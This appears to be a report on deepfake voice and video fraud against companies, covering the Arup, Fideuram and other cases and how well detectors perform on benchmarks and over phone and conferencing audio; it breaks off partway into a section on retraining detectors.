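# Deepfake fraud and deepfake detection: the Arup case and whether detectors can keep pace

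## How voice and video deepfakes are made and how detectors judge them

In deepfake fraud, a criminal uses a synthetic voice or face to pose as someone the victim trusts. In companies, it builds on an older scheme called CEO fraud, in which someone posing as a senior executive orders an employee to make a payment. The most widely reported instance, according to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026), is the 2024 case of the engineering firm Arup, where a finance employee authorised a $25 million transfer after a video call with synthetic colleagues. Companies and university groups have responded with detectors, programs that score how likely a recording or live stream is to be synthetic.

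CEO fraud doesn't require synthetic media. Europol's warning *CEO/Business Email Compromise (BEC) Fraud* describes how a fraudster who knows the organisation well typically emails or calls an employee who can make payments, pretending to be the chief executive or finance chief. The fraudster mentions a sensitive matter, such as a merger or a tax inspection, asks for secrecy and speed, and tells the employee to skip the normal approvals. Police often classify such cases as "business email compromise", which also includes fake invoices. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the annual report of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from business email compromise at $3.05 billion. Businesses reported AI in cases worth more than $30 million, about 1% of that total, but this figure includes only cases where victims noticed the AI and reported it.

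A call in the sender's voice, or a video meeting showing the sender's face, can convince an employee who doubts an email. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and played short clips to 604 listeners. The typical listener judged a real voice and its clone to be the same speaker in 83% of pairs, compared with 11% for pairs of different people with similar voices. A second group of listeners, who knew that some clips were synthetic, identified 61% of the clones but also called about a third of the real voices fake.

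Those listeners had never met the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises the possibility that a clone is less convincing to someone who knows the original voice well, since people have robust memories of the voices of partners and friends. This may give companies little protection. The warning signs on the Europol page include direct contact from a senior official the employee does not normally deal with, whose voice the employee would therefore know only slightly.

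### Voice clones and face swaps

A deepfake is audio, an image or video of a person, made or altered with machine learning to pass for real. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) used the term only for video with a swapped face, while the review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) also covers speech.

A voice clone is a synthetic voice built from recordings of a particular person to sound like them. Cloning depends on separating what someone says from who is saying it. A speech model first learns from a very large number of recordings how speakers in general pronounce written words. To clone one speaker, the software converts a sample of that person's speech into a list of numbers that represents the timbre and manner of the voice. The model then uses those numbers and a new text to predict a code for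 each successive fraction of a second of sound. A final component turns the codes into an audible waveform.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model, trained on more than five million hours of speech, that can clone a voice from a three-second sample. The team has released the model for anyone to use. Its smallest version produces the first sound about a tenth of a second after receiving text. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with three other cloning systems and found it the best on intelligibility and pitch but behind on prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. The kind of speech being imitated (reading aloud, talking in a meeting or speaking with emotion) explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system did.

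Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. The impostor talks, and the software keeps the words while replacing the voice. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a converter that processes incoming speech in 20-millisecond slices without waiting for later audio.

A face swap is video that replaces one person's face with another's but keeps the original expression and movement. Dolhansky and colleagues explain the classic design, which uses one encoder and two decoders. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a compact code, and a decoder rebuilds a picture from the code. During training, faces of person A and person B pass through the same encoder, but each person's codes go only to that person's decoder. The shared encoder learns to capture what their pictures have in common, such as pose and lighting, and each decoder learns the features of a single face. To make the swap, the software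 encodes a frame of A and sends the code through B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's pose and lighting.

In the dataset built by Dolhansky and colleagues, that face is a square at most 256 pixels on a side, and it has to be put back into the full picture. They blended a thin strip along its edge, because blending the whole face tended to average the two people. Many off-the-shelf tools cut the patch off at the eyebrows, which can leave two pairs of eyebrows in the finished video. In 2020, each new pair of faces took about a day of training on one graphics processor. Other methods in the dataset could already work from a few pictures of the person they imitated.

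Fraudsters can prepare a deepfake clip in advance or alter a voice or face during the call, and the difference matters a great deal. Someone preparing a clip can discard bad takes and retouch good ones, but the clip cannot answer an unexpected question. A live deepfake can, because a person is behind it, but the software has to transform the voice or face as it arrives, which adds a delay. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), six people made gestures on request with and without a live face swap running, and the swapped sessions typically took a second longer to satisfy the checking software. According to *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025), criminals have begun to use live deepfakes for phishing in video meetings. The distinction is less clear for voices, because a clone that starts speaking a tenth of a second after it gets its text can also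 hold up one side of a conversation.

### From labelled examples to a score

Engineers train a detector by collecting recordings, labeling each one real or fake, and letting the software adjust itself until the fakes score higher than the real ones. The trained detector then gives each new recording a score and flags it as fake if the score is above a threshold that someone has set.

*SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for phone calls. It measures properties of the sound, such as the energy in each frequency band, and passes them to a set of decision trees trained on labelled real and synthetic speech. A second component, trained only on genuine speech, scores departures from it. In the paper's tests, the trees accounted for nearly all of the detection and the second component performed weakly, so the detector depended heavily on having been trained on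 labelled examples of the fakes it was meant to catch. Depending on the score, the system logs the call, issues a challenge or cuts the call off, and the operator decides how many false alarms to tolerate at each step.

Detectors base their scores on several kinds of cues. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) argue that each kind rests on an assumption about how the fake was made.

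Spatial cues are flaws within a single frame, such as a seam where the face meets the hair, lighting that does not match the room, or misshapen teeth. The seam comes from pasting a face into a picture. Newer diffusion generators, which build an image by removing noise step by step, can produce the face and its surroundings together, which leaves no seam.

Frequency cues appear when software breaks a picture or a sound into its component frequencies. Generators that enlarge small images tend to leave regular patterns in those frequencies. In speech, Banerjee and colleagues find the strongest traces in the high frequencies, between 8 and 11 kilohertz. They also measure the faint noise that a real microphone adds to every recording, which fakes lack. These traces are specific to particular tools, and Ho and colleagues note that combining tools or processing the output afterwards alters or erases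 them.

Temporal cues are inconsistencies between frames, such as flicker, a face that gradually stops looking like the same person, or lips out of sync with the words. Generators that model several frames together have removed many of these inconsistencies.

Biological cues include blinking, gaze direction and the slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat. Ho and colleagues report that high-resolution generators can now imitate these too. The pulse signal is easily disrupted even in genuine video, and Gazis and colleagues list poor light, make-up, movement and a camera's automatic exposure among the causes. Gaze may be more reliable in a call. Because the defender's side knows what the other party's screen is showing, the method in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* can estimate which part of the screen the face is looking at and compare that with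 how people look at each other in conversation.

Phone and conferencing systems alter every call, genuine or fake, before it reaches the detector. Their codecs, programs that compress sound and pictures for transmission, discard detail that may include the cues a detector needs. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a phone channel that removes everything above 4 kilohertz, including the whole band where they find the strongest traces of synthesis. Their detector was 98.75% accurate on full-band recordings and 94.75% accurate on phone-quality ones. They attribute much of the gap to the lost frequencies, but the two sets also contained different speakers and different fakes, so the phone channel's share is unknown. Raza adds that packet-loss concealment, which networks use to cover gaps in a call, also distorts the traces.

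### Accuracy, thresholds and unfamiliar fakes

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The false alarm rate is the share of real recordings or calls that the detector wrongly flags as fake. A small pilot in *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested a detector on 50 video clips, 24 fake and 26 real. The detector caught 22 of the fakes and flagged 2 of the real clips, so its accuracy was 46 in 50, or 92%, and its false alarm rate was 2 in 26, or about 8%. The middle row of the table shows this result. The other two rows are invented examples of what might happen if the operator moved the threshold.

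| Threshold | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Real clips flagged | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (invented) | 24 | 0 | 6 | 23% | 88% |
| As reported | 22 | 2 | 2 | 8% | 92% |
| Higher (invented) | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 88% |

At the lower threshold, the detector catches every fake but wrongly flags nearly a quarter of the genuine speakers, while at the higher one it flags no genuine speakers but misses a quarter of the fakes. Accuracy is the same at both thresholds, so a company can't use accuracy alone to tell which kind of detector it is buying. Researchers on synthetic speech often report the equal error rate instead, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine speakers flagged. In the phone-quality test by Banerjee and colleagues, it was about 5%.

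AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. Live face swaps add a delay, and in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, response time alone gave an AUC of about 0.65, meaning that a random swapped response was slower than a random genuine one about 65 times in 100. When people were asked to cover part of the face, the figure rose to 0.80. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but an operator has to pick one threshold and accept its errors. Ho and colleagues also point out that AUC stays the same however rare fakes are among the calls.

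Each of these figures holds for a particular set of recordings. Generalisation is how well a detector does on fakes made or transmitted in ways absent from its training data. Gazis and colleagues warn that many detectors learn the quirks of one dataset and treat them as signs of forgery. Testing on material from the same dataset will not reveal this problem. Banerjee and colleagues tested on new recordings, but every synthesis system in the test had also produced training examples, and they leave unfamiliar systems to later work. The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020 used a stricter method, ranking its entries on a black-box test set, which is material that a detector's makers never see.

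### Uploaded files and live calls

One way a company can use a detector is to check a file, such as a voicemail or a recorded video message, before anyone acts on it. The examiner has the whole recording and can study it for as long as the payment can be delayed. The examiner can run several detectors on it, and a specialist can study the camera traces and compression history. Barrington and colleagues observe that most detection techniques work this way, after the event.

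A detector can also warn someone while the call is going on. Computing speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper from a company that sells detectors, lists processing times for commercial audio systems of about a tenth of a second to 1.2 seconds per file. Those times are for complete files, however. For a live call, designers have to choose how much speech the detector waits for, and a warning is useless if it comes after the employee has released the money.

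A detector on a live call also has to decide repeatedly. If it scores a half-hour call every five seconds, it produces 360 scores, and at a false alarm rate of 1% per score, a genuine call would trigger between three and four warnings on average. Banerjee and colleagues smooth the score over time to make the verdict steadier, but this slows the detector's reaction. Raza lists the length of the listening window, the frequency of updates and the false alarm rate among the questions that research has neglected. Raza also includes the task of comparing the caller with reference samples of the person they claim to be, which a detector that checks files can often skip.

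Researchers have studied deepfake detection much more in recorded files than in live calls. Raza sorted 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 by keyword and found 111 on synthetic speech, almost all about recorded utterances. The sample includes few papers from security conferences, where some work on live calls may have appeared. Raza's survey also covers 13 widely cited benchmarks, none of which tests a detector on a live stream.

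## Reported frauds from 2019 to 2026 and what they establish

Four frauds against companies have enough public detail to be traced from the first contact to the missing money. The earliest dates from 2019, and the most recent is a set of allegations that no court has yet tested. The evidence that the criminals used AI differs from case to case, and in some cases it is weak.

### A UK energy firm, March 2019

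In March 2019, the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the head of the firm's German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary within the hour, and he did. *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (The Wall Street Journal, 2019) attributes this account to the British firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which paid the claim in full and declined to name either company.

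The fraudsters called twice more. In the second call, they said the parent company had already sent money to reimburse the British firm. In the third, later that day, the fake boss asked for another payment. The reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number, so the executive had reason to be suspicious, and he did not pay again.

City AM's *UK energy boss conned out of £200,000 in ‘deep fake’ fraud* gives the victim's own version, taken from the Mail on Sunday, which differs in some details. The fraudsters sent emails as well as calling, and promised to replace the money the next day. The manager eventually rang his real boss, and while they were talking, the impostor called on the other phone. He called again a minute later and hung up when the manager asked who was speaking. In both versions the late repayment and the foreign number exposed the fraud, though the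 manager still thought the impostor's voice was "identical" to his boss's.

That resemblance is also the main evidence for a voice clone. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at Euler Hermes, told The Wall Street Journal that the executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Kirsch believed the criminals had used commercial software, and when he tried one such product on his own voice, he thought the result sounded real. His test makes a clone plausible for 2019 but doesn't rule out a good mimic. In Barrington and colleagues' study, listeners sometimes mistook two people with similar voices for one speaker, even without mimicry.

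Impostors had also managed this kind of call by simpler means. Fox News' *israel says con men stole millions from global companies* describes suspects accused of phoning European companies, posing as senior executives and ordering large transfers. The story doesn't mention AI, and it gives an estimate of $1.8 billion for companies' losses to such frauds over two years. In the energy firm's case, the money moved from Hungary to Mexico and then elsewhere. The police investigation ended without identifying any suspects, so there may never be better evidence about how the criminals produced the voice.

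### Arup in Hong Kong, January 2024

The Arup fraud began in mid-January 2024, when a finance employee in the firm's Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK, about a secret transaction. Prakash (2024) reports in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that the employee was suspicious at first, but put the doubts aside after joining a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts over a week, according to South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office in the UK.

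The police received a report on 29 January and described the case to journalists in February, without naming Arup. According to Hong Kong Free Press, Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan said that everyone in the conference except the victim was an imitation. The fraudsters had imitated the real people using video and audio found on YouTube. Chan added that the videos were made in advance and involved no dialogue with the victim.

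According to the police, the Arup employee watched prepared clips, which could not have answered questions, although people often imagine the call as a live meeting in which several deepfakes talked with the employee. The South China Morning Post, however, reports that the employee received instructions for the 15 transfers after joining the conference. Both accounts could be right if the clips included an order to make the transfers, or if the details came through another channel. It is also unclear whether there was one conference or several, since the police spoke of "calls" in the plural.

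If the police are right that the video was prerecorded, the fraud required much less advanced technology than a live face swap would. It would also have been easier to expose, because a recording cannot respond to requests such as those Prakash recommends making on a video call, to turn one's head or pick up a pencil.

Arup came forward in May 2024, confirming to Prakash that "fake voices and images were used" and saying that the criminals had not compromised its internal systems. This and the police statement make the evidence for deepfakes much stronger than in the 2019 case, though neither Arup nor the police explained how they had established that the footage was synthetic. The firm declined to give Construction Briefing any details for *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam* while the investigation continued. Police had made no arrests when they announced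 the case in February, and the reports from that spring mention no recovered money.

### Fideuram, February 2026

Two years later, criminals took more than four times as much from a bank. Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. It called for urgent transfers to save a foreign deal that interested Intesa. As Avico (2026) explains in *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram*, the money supposedly had to come from Fideuram's treasury because Intesa could not make the transfers itself for practical reasons.

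A caller, apparently a senior partner at a prominent law firm, then confirmed the instruction by phone. Molesini told the finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports a total of €95 million, and Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports that the money was gone within hours.

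Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. According to Reuters, cooperation between China, Portugal and Italy recovered roughly €53 million, while some €36 million is still missing after passing through a chain of accounts into cryptocurrency. Those sums leave €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. The headline of Zazoom's *Truffa da 95mln di € a Fideuram tramite finto Whatsapp Ai* (2026), a news aggregator entry, gives €59 million recovered. That would close the gap, but the figure may have been calculated by subtracting 36 from 95. The missing sum could instead be larger than most reports suggest, since Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) gives it as "at least" €36 million.

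The claim that the callers cloned the lawyer's voice comes from two anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. Nobody has said publicly how investigators know that the voice was synthetic, or whether Molesini had ever spoken to the real lawyer. If he had not, a caller could have impersonated the lawyer without cloning the voice. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) describes the lawyer as a well-known figure in business law, so it is plausible that the two were acquainted.

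The lawyer's call was also the only point in the reported sequence at which a voice detector could have helped, because Messina's supposed message was text and the finance department took its orders from the real chairman. Molesini resigned in March for what he called personal reasons. Neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation, according to Reuters. One of its sources said that Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national living outside Europe on suspicion of computer fraud.

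### The US indictment of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The US Department of Justice announced it in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean what most people call AI. Police arrested the three men in Spain and the UK between June and September, and the United States is seeking their extradition. The details below are prosecutors' allegations, and all three men are presumed innocent.

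According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group often approached a company's accounting staff. It emailed an employee in the chief executive's name to ask for help with a confidential transaction, then used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a phone or video call. The fake executive referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, also played by a member of the group, who told the employee where to wire the money. Edelson's *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (2026) reports that some of the first messages came through electronic signature services such as DocuSign.

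Soall allegedly played British lawyers using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a small news site's summary of the prosecutors' announcement, adds that the script included lines to persuade employees not to discuss the calls with colleagues. Greig's *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (2026) reports that the group then moved the money through accounts in the United States, Europe, the UAE and China and converted it to cryptocurrency.

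Prosecutors say the scheme took more than $129 million. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) dates the alleged scheme from July 2024 to February 2026 and lists the losses of six victims, from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. These losses total $31.9 million, about a quarter of the prosecutors' figure, and the other victims have not been publicly identified.

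Edelson also describes a failed attempt. In October 2024, an employee at a large New York investment firm received a message from someone posing as the chief executive about a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement, and then contacted the supposed lawyer. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it. Edelson does not explain why the department intervened.

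Prosecutors may hold recordings or software that would prove the use of AI, but their announcement does not name the tools or describe how the imitation worked. Even a conviction might not establish that AI was used, since wire fraud is a crime however the caller produced the voice. The script suggests that the fraud relied partly on ordinary acting, particularly in the lawyer calls, where the employee may have had no real voice to compare with the false one.

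### The four cases side by side

| Case | First contact | What was reportedly faked | Money sent | What raised the alarm | Who says AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK energy firm, 2019 | Phone call from the "boss" | Voice of the parent's chief executive | €220,000; insurer paid the claim | Late repayment, Austrian number | The insurer's fraud expert |
| Arup, 2024 | Message from the "finance chief" | Faces and voices of several colleagues | HK$200 million; no recovery reported | Check with head office | Police and Arup |
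| Fideuram, 2026 | WhatsApp message from the "chief executive" | Voice of a lawyer | €95 million; about €53 million recovered | Irregular transfers | Two unnamed sources |
| US indictment (alleged), 2024 to 2026 | Usually a message from the "chief executive" | Voices, sometimes faces, of executives and lawyers | More than $129 million; recovery not stated | Not stated, apart from the operations department in the failed attempt | Prosecutors |

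None of these reports mentions a detector running on any of the calls. That is not surprising for 2019, since The Wall Street Journal describes products for detecting deepfake recordings as a recent development. A bank could have bought one by 2026, but the coverage of Fideuram does not establish whether it had.

When the reports explain how a fraud was discovered, the clue came from the payment, the phone number or a conversation with the real company. People may also notice bad deepfakes in cases that go unreported. An employee who hears something odd and hangs up loses no money, so an insurer or newspaper is unlikely to learn of the call.

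### How common such fraud is

The available counts differ widely. The FBI's figure for 2025, just over $30 million, is probably too low. It covers only business email compromise in which the victim noticed and reported AI. The five American victims named in the New York case allegedly lost $20.4 million in total. Part of that loss may fall outside 2025, but these five are only some of the alleged victims of a single group.

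Pindrop, a company that sells protection against voice fraud, gives a much higher estimate. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes its survey of more than 250 US security leaders, 74% of whom said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake attack in the past year. A quarter of that group reported losses above $1 million, although the article gives this once as the cost of a single incident and once as a total. Either way, about 46 organisations would have lost more than $46 million between them, which exceeds the FBI's figure for the whole country. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the survey covers a later period and includes the cost of staff time and clean-up.

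A bigger problem is that the attacks were only suspected, and a suspicion can be wrong. Listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues, who knew that some clips were synthetic, often mistook real ones for fakes. Security leaders who read about deepfakes every week may be just as quick to suspect one. A suspected attack also doesn't have to involve a payment. Palmer's examples of deepfake use include North Korean hackers posing as job applicants. The 74% is therefore better evidence of how worried companies are than of how many deepfake callers have asked them for money.

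Many losses probably never become public. The Fideuram fraud of February 2026 became public in September, when the newspaper Corriere della Sera reported it. Arup waited about four months to identify itself, and the energy firm defrauded in 2019 remains unnamed. A company that recovers its money or absorbs the loss has little reason to announce that an employee paid an impostor. The known cases therefore over-represent large sums and victims whose insurers, police or prosecutors spoke to the press.

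Failed attempts are even harder to count. According to ABC News, the group in the New York indictment allegedly targeted thousands of companies. If the unnamed victims lost about as much on average as the six named ones, there would be around two dozen victims, and at most about one approach in a hundred would have succeeded. This rough estimate is weak evidence about voice clones, since many of the approaches may have ended with an unanswered email. Arup's chief information officer told Construction Briefing that the firm faced regular attacks, including voice spoofing and deepfakes, and that their number was rising sharply, but gave no figures.

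Nobody knows how a detector would have scored these calls, because the reports include no recordings. The reports also do not identify the software behind the fakes, so researchers cannot test a detector on calls recreated with the same tools. Conditions would have differed greatly between cases. The energy firm's executive and Molesini each heard a voice on the phone, where compression can remove traces of synthesis, while the Arup employee apparently watched prepared footage in a video conference.

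## Tests of detectors from the 2020 challenge to 2026

Without recordings from the frauds, the evidence on detectors has to come from researchers' test sets. The best known came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest that Facebook (now Meta) launched in December 2019 with Microsoft and several universities.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The organisers filmed 3,426 paid actors and used 960 of them to make more than 100,000 deepfake clips. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants trained detectors on this material and submitted more than 35,000 models. During the contest, a public leaderboard ranked the entries on 4,000 clips. The final ranking used a black-box test set of 10,000 clips, half of them deepfakes. Half of the test clips came from the internet, and the rest showed actors who were not in the training material.

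Each entry gave every clip a probability of being fake, and the organisers ranked the entries by log loss, lower scores being better. Log loss is the average of −ln(p) over all clips, where p is the probability the entry gave to the correct answer. The loss on a clip is only 0.01 if p is 99% but 4.6 if p is 1%, so confident mistakes worsen the score sharply. Answering "50%" for every clip gives a score of 0.693. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 0.428. Dolhansky and colleagues report that about 40% of submissions scored worse than 0.69, so they did worse than answering "50%" every time.

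Meta reported that the top entry on the public leaderboard reached 82.56% accuracy. Seferbekov's winning entry, which had ranked fourth on that leaderboard, reached 65.18% on the black-box set. The next four finishers had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th in public. However, the final scores were close, with only 0.009 of log loss between first and fifth place.

Meta seems to have calculated the winner's 65.18% accuracy from its log loss, because −ln(0.6518) is 0.428, which matches that loss exactly. If so, the figure is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the winner gave to the correct answers, and the share of correct verdicts was probably higher than 65%, since a few confident mistakes pull such an average down sharply. Even an ordinary accuracy of 65.18% would not mean that the winner caught that share of deepfakes, because accuracy normally counts verdicts on real clips as well,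 and guessing would give 50% here.

By the same conversion, Seferbekov's log loss of 0.198 on the contest-made half of the black-box set becomes 82%, and his 0.66 on the internet half becomes 52%. The public leaderboard had used only contest-made clips. The winner therefore did about as well on new contest-made clips as the leader had done on the public leaderboard, and nearly all of the drop came from the internet clips.

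Dolhansky and colleagues still concluded from the internet clips that a detector trained on the contest's own deepfakes could be a valuable aid to someone analysing a suspicious video. The best AUC on these clips was 0.734, clearly better than guessing, even though the deepfakes were unfamiliar. The log loss could still be poor because AUC depends only on the order of the scores and ignores overconfidence.

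The contest provides little evidence about phone fraud. The organisers replaced the voice in some clips but did not count an altered voice as a deepfake, so an entry that flagged a real face with a synthetic voice would have lost points. Meta called deepfake detection "still very much an unsolved problem" and suggested considering a video's context and origin as well as its images.

### Deepfakes that circulated in 2024

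In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors only on material that had actually circulated. Most of it came from social media and TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used at first mainly by journalists and fact-checkers. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Because people submitted items they found suspicious, the collection probably contains more hard cases than a random sample would.

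Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of manipulation, such as lips out of sync with speech. They excluded anything they could not classify. When the team leader rechecked a tenth of the data, the leader's labels differed from the originals for 7% to 9% of items, mostly over whether to call something "unknown".

Chandra and colleagues compared how open-source detectors performed on this collection and on the datasets the detectors' makers had used. AUC fell from nearly 1 to roughly the level of guessing, a relative drop of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The video figure may be too high, since the scores listed for the three main video detectors imply a drop of about 41%. The best of the three still reached an AUC of 0.63.

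Commercial products did much better. The researchers tested 22 models from companies including Pindrop, Hive and Reality Defender, and agreed not to reveal which company got which score. The best AUC was 0.79 for video, 0.90 for images and 0.93 for audio. None reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues consider a conservative estimate of trained human analysts' accuracy.

The audio score is the least reliable of the three. When the labellers could not trace a recording to a source, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. An untraceable clone that those detectors missed therefore could not enter the test as a fake. The researchers acknowledge that this favours commercial audio detectors.

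The researchers also retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector's score rose from 0.63 to 0.82 and the best audio detector's from 0.58 to 0.92, close to the commercial scores. This suggests that much of what companies sell is access to better training data. But both parts of the collection came from the same year and the same sources, so the test measures how well a detector adapts to known fakes, not how well it would detect the following year's.

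### The benchmarks of 2026

The gap remained two years later. For *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues built a dataset, DeepFake-MIX, from 26 forgery methods and about 5,000 clips from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. One detector's accuracy fell from 99% on its usual benchmark to 69% on the social-media clips. Captions and stickers contributed to the loss, and another detector's accuracy fell from 80% to 49% when comments scrolled across the picture. Video meetings have few such overlays, so this part of the loss may not apply to corporate fraud.

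*DF26* (2026) uses videos of public speaking from seven recent video generators. Several leading detectors scored near chance on them. Detectors that compare successive frames did poorly, though they had scored highly on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces. People also found the DF26 fakes harder to spot than older ones.

A high score may not show much skill at detecting forgery either. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a general-purpose video model not trained to find deepfakes, left it unchanged, and added only a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. On a benchmark of 31 video generators, it reached an AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector. They conclude that the benchmark largely measures general understanding of video.

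That result can also be read as encouraging, because the classifier had seen fakes from only one of the 31 generators yet did well on most of the others. General models may therefore pick up cues that carry over between generators. The classifier's scores varied widely, though, from 0.63 on the hardest generator to 1.00 on the easiest. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) reports a similar spread for voices. One detector had an equal error rate of 3% on speech from one generator and 45% on speech from another, where guessing gives 50%. However good its average is, that detector gives a company almost no help against a caller using the second generator.

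Commercial detectors' scores have the same problem, and the choice of threshold adds another. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five named services on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real. The table shows each service's AUC and its verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 for calling an image fake.

| Service | AUC | Fakes caught | Real images flagged |
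|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.98 | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 0.92 | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 0.90 | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 0.89 | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 0.70 | 25% | 0 of 21 |

TruthScan and Hive ranked the images slightly better than Reality Defender did but caught less than half as many fakes, so a customer who kept the default threshold would have missed most of them. A lower threshold would catch more fakes, but the test is too small to show how many more real images it would wrongly flag. A service that wrongly flagged 5% of real images would still have about a one-in-three chance of flagging none of the test's 21 real images. The test also covers only still images, which were not used in any of the four frauds.

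### Voices over phones and conferencing apps

In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used real phone calls, whereas Banerjee and colleagues had only simulated a phone line. They had 80 people role-play genuine and fraudulent conversations with call-centre agents. The "fraudsters" typed or prepared text for one of ten speech generators, then either fed the voice directly into the phone or played it through a loudspeaker. None of these calls were used to train the detectors.

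The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of genuine speech would trigger a false alarm. Their best overall system then caught 88% of the fake voices fed in directly and 76% of those played through a loudspeaker, averaged over decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech. These are probably the most relevant published results for a fraudulent phone call, but they don't cover voice conversion.

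Training data mattered more than detector size. A small detector trained partly on voices that had passed through phone calls beat detectors almost ninety times its size trained only on standard research recordings. Delgado and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore put more effort into collecting realistic calls and less into building larger detectors.

Conferencing apps alter speech in other ways, for example by suppressing noise and echoes. For *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) played real and synthetic speech through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recorded the audio received. A detector trained on the original files had an equal error rate of 5.4% on similar files and 13.8% on the transmitted versions. Training on transmitted speech instead lowered the error rate on transmitted speech to 8.4%. The researchers then used matched pairs to train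 a detector to represent each speech sound the same way before and after transmission, which lowered the rate to 6.8%.

Detectors trained on eight older public datasets had error rates between 34% and 49% on the transmitted speech. Their error rates were almost as high on the original files, so transmission was not the main cause of the errors. Their training data came from different recordings and voice generators.

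Some acoustic features survive compression better than others, but they may be less useful for detection to begin with. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) built one simple detector from 36 features and another from four that measure the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract. Compression raised the first detector's equal error rate from 9.5% to 23.5% and the second's from 17.0% to 22.9%, so both were then wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

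### Whether retraining closes the gap

In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly improvements in fakes make existing detectors obsolete. They trained a detector on one version of a dataset of webcam videos and tested it on a later version made with different tools. The share of fakes it caught fell from 99% to 64%. A detector trained on the later version caught 99% of the fakes in it.

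In each row of the table below, training on material like the test restored a good part of the loss.

| Test | Measure | Familiar material | Unfamiliar material | After training on similar material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
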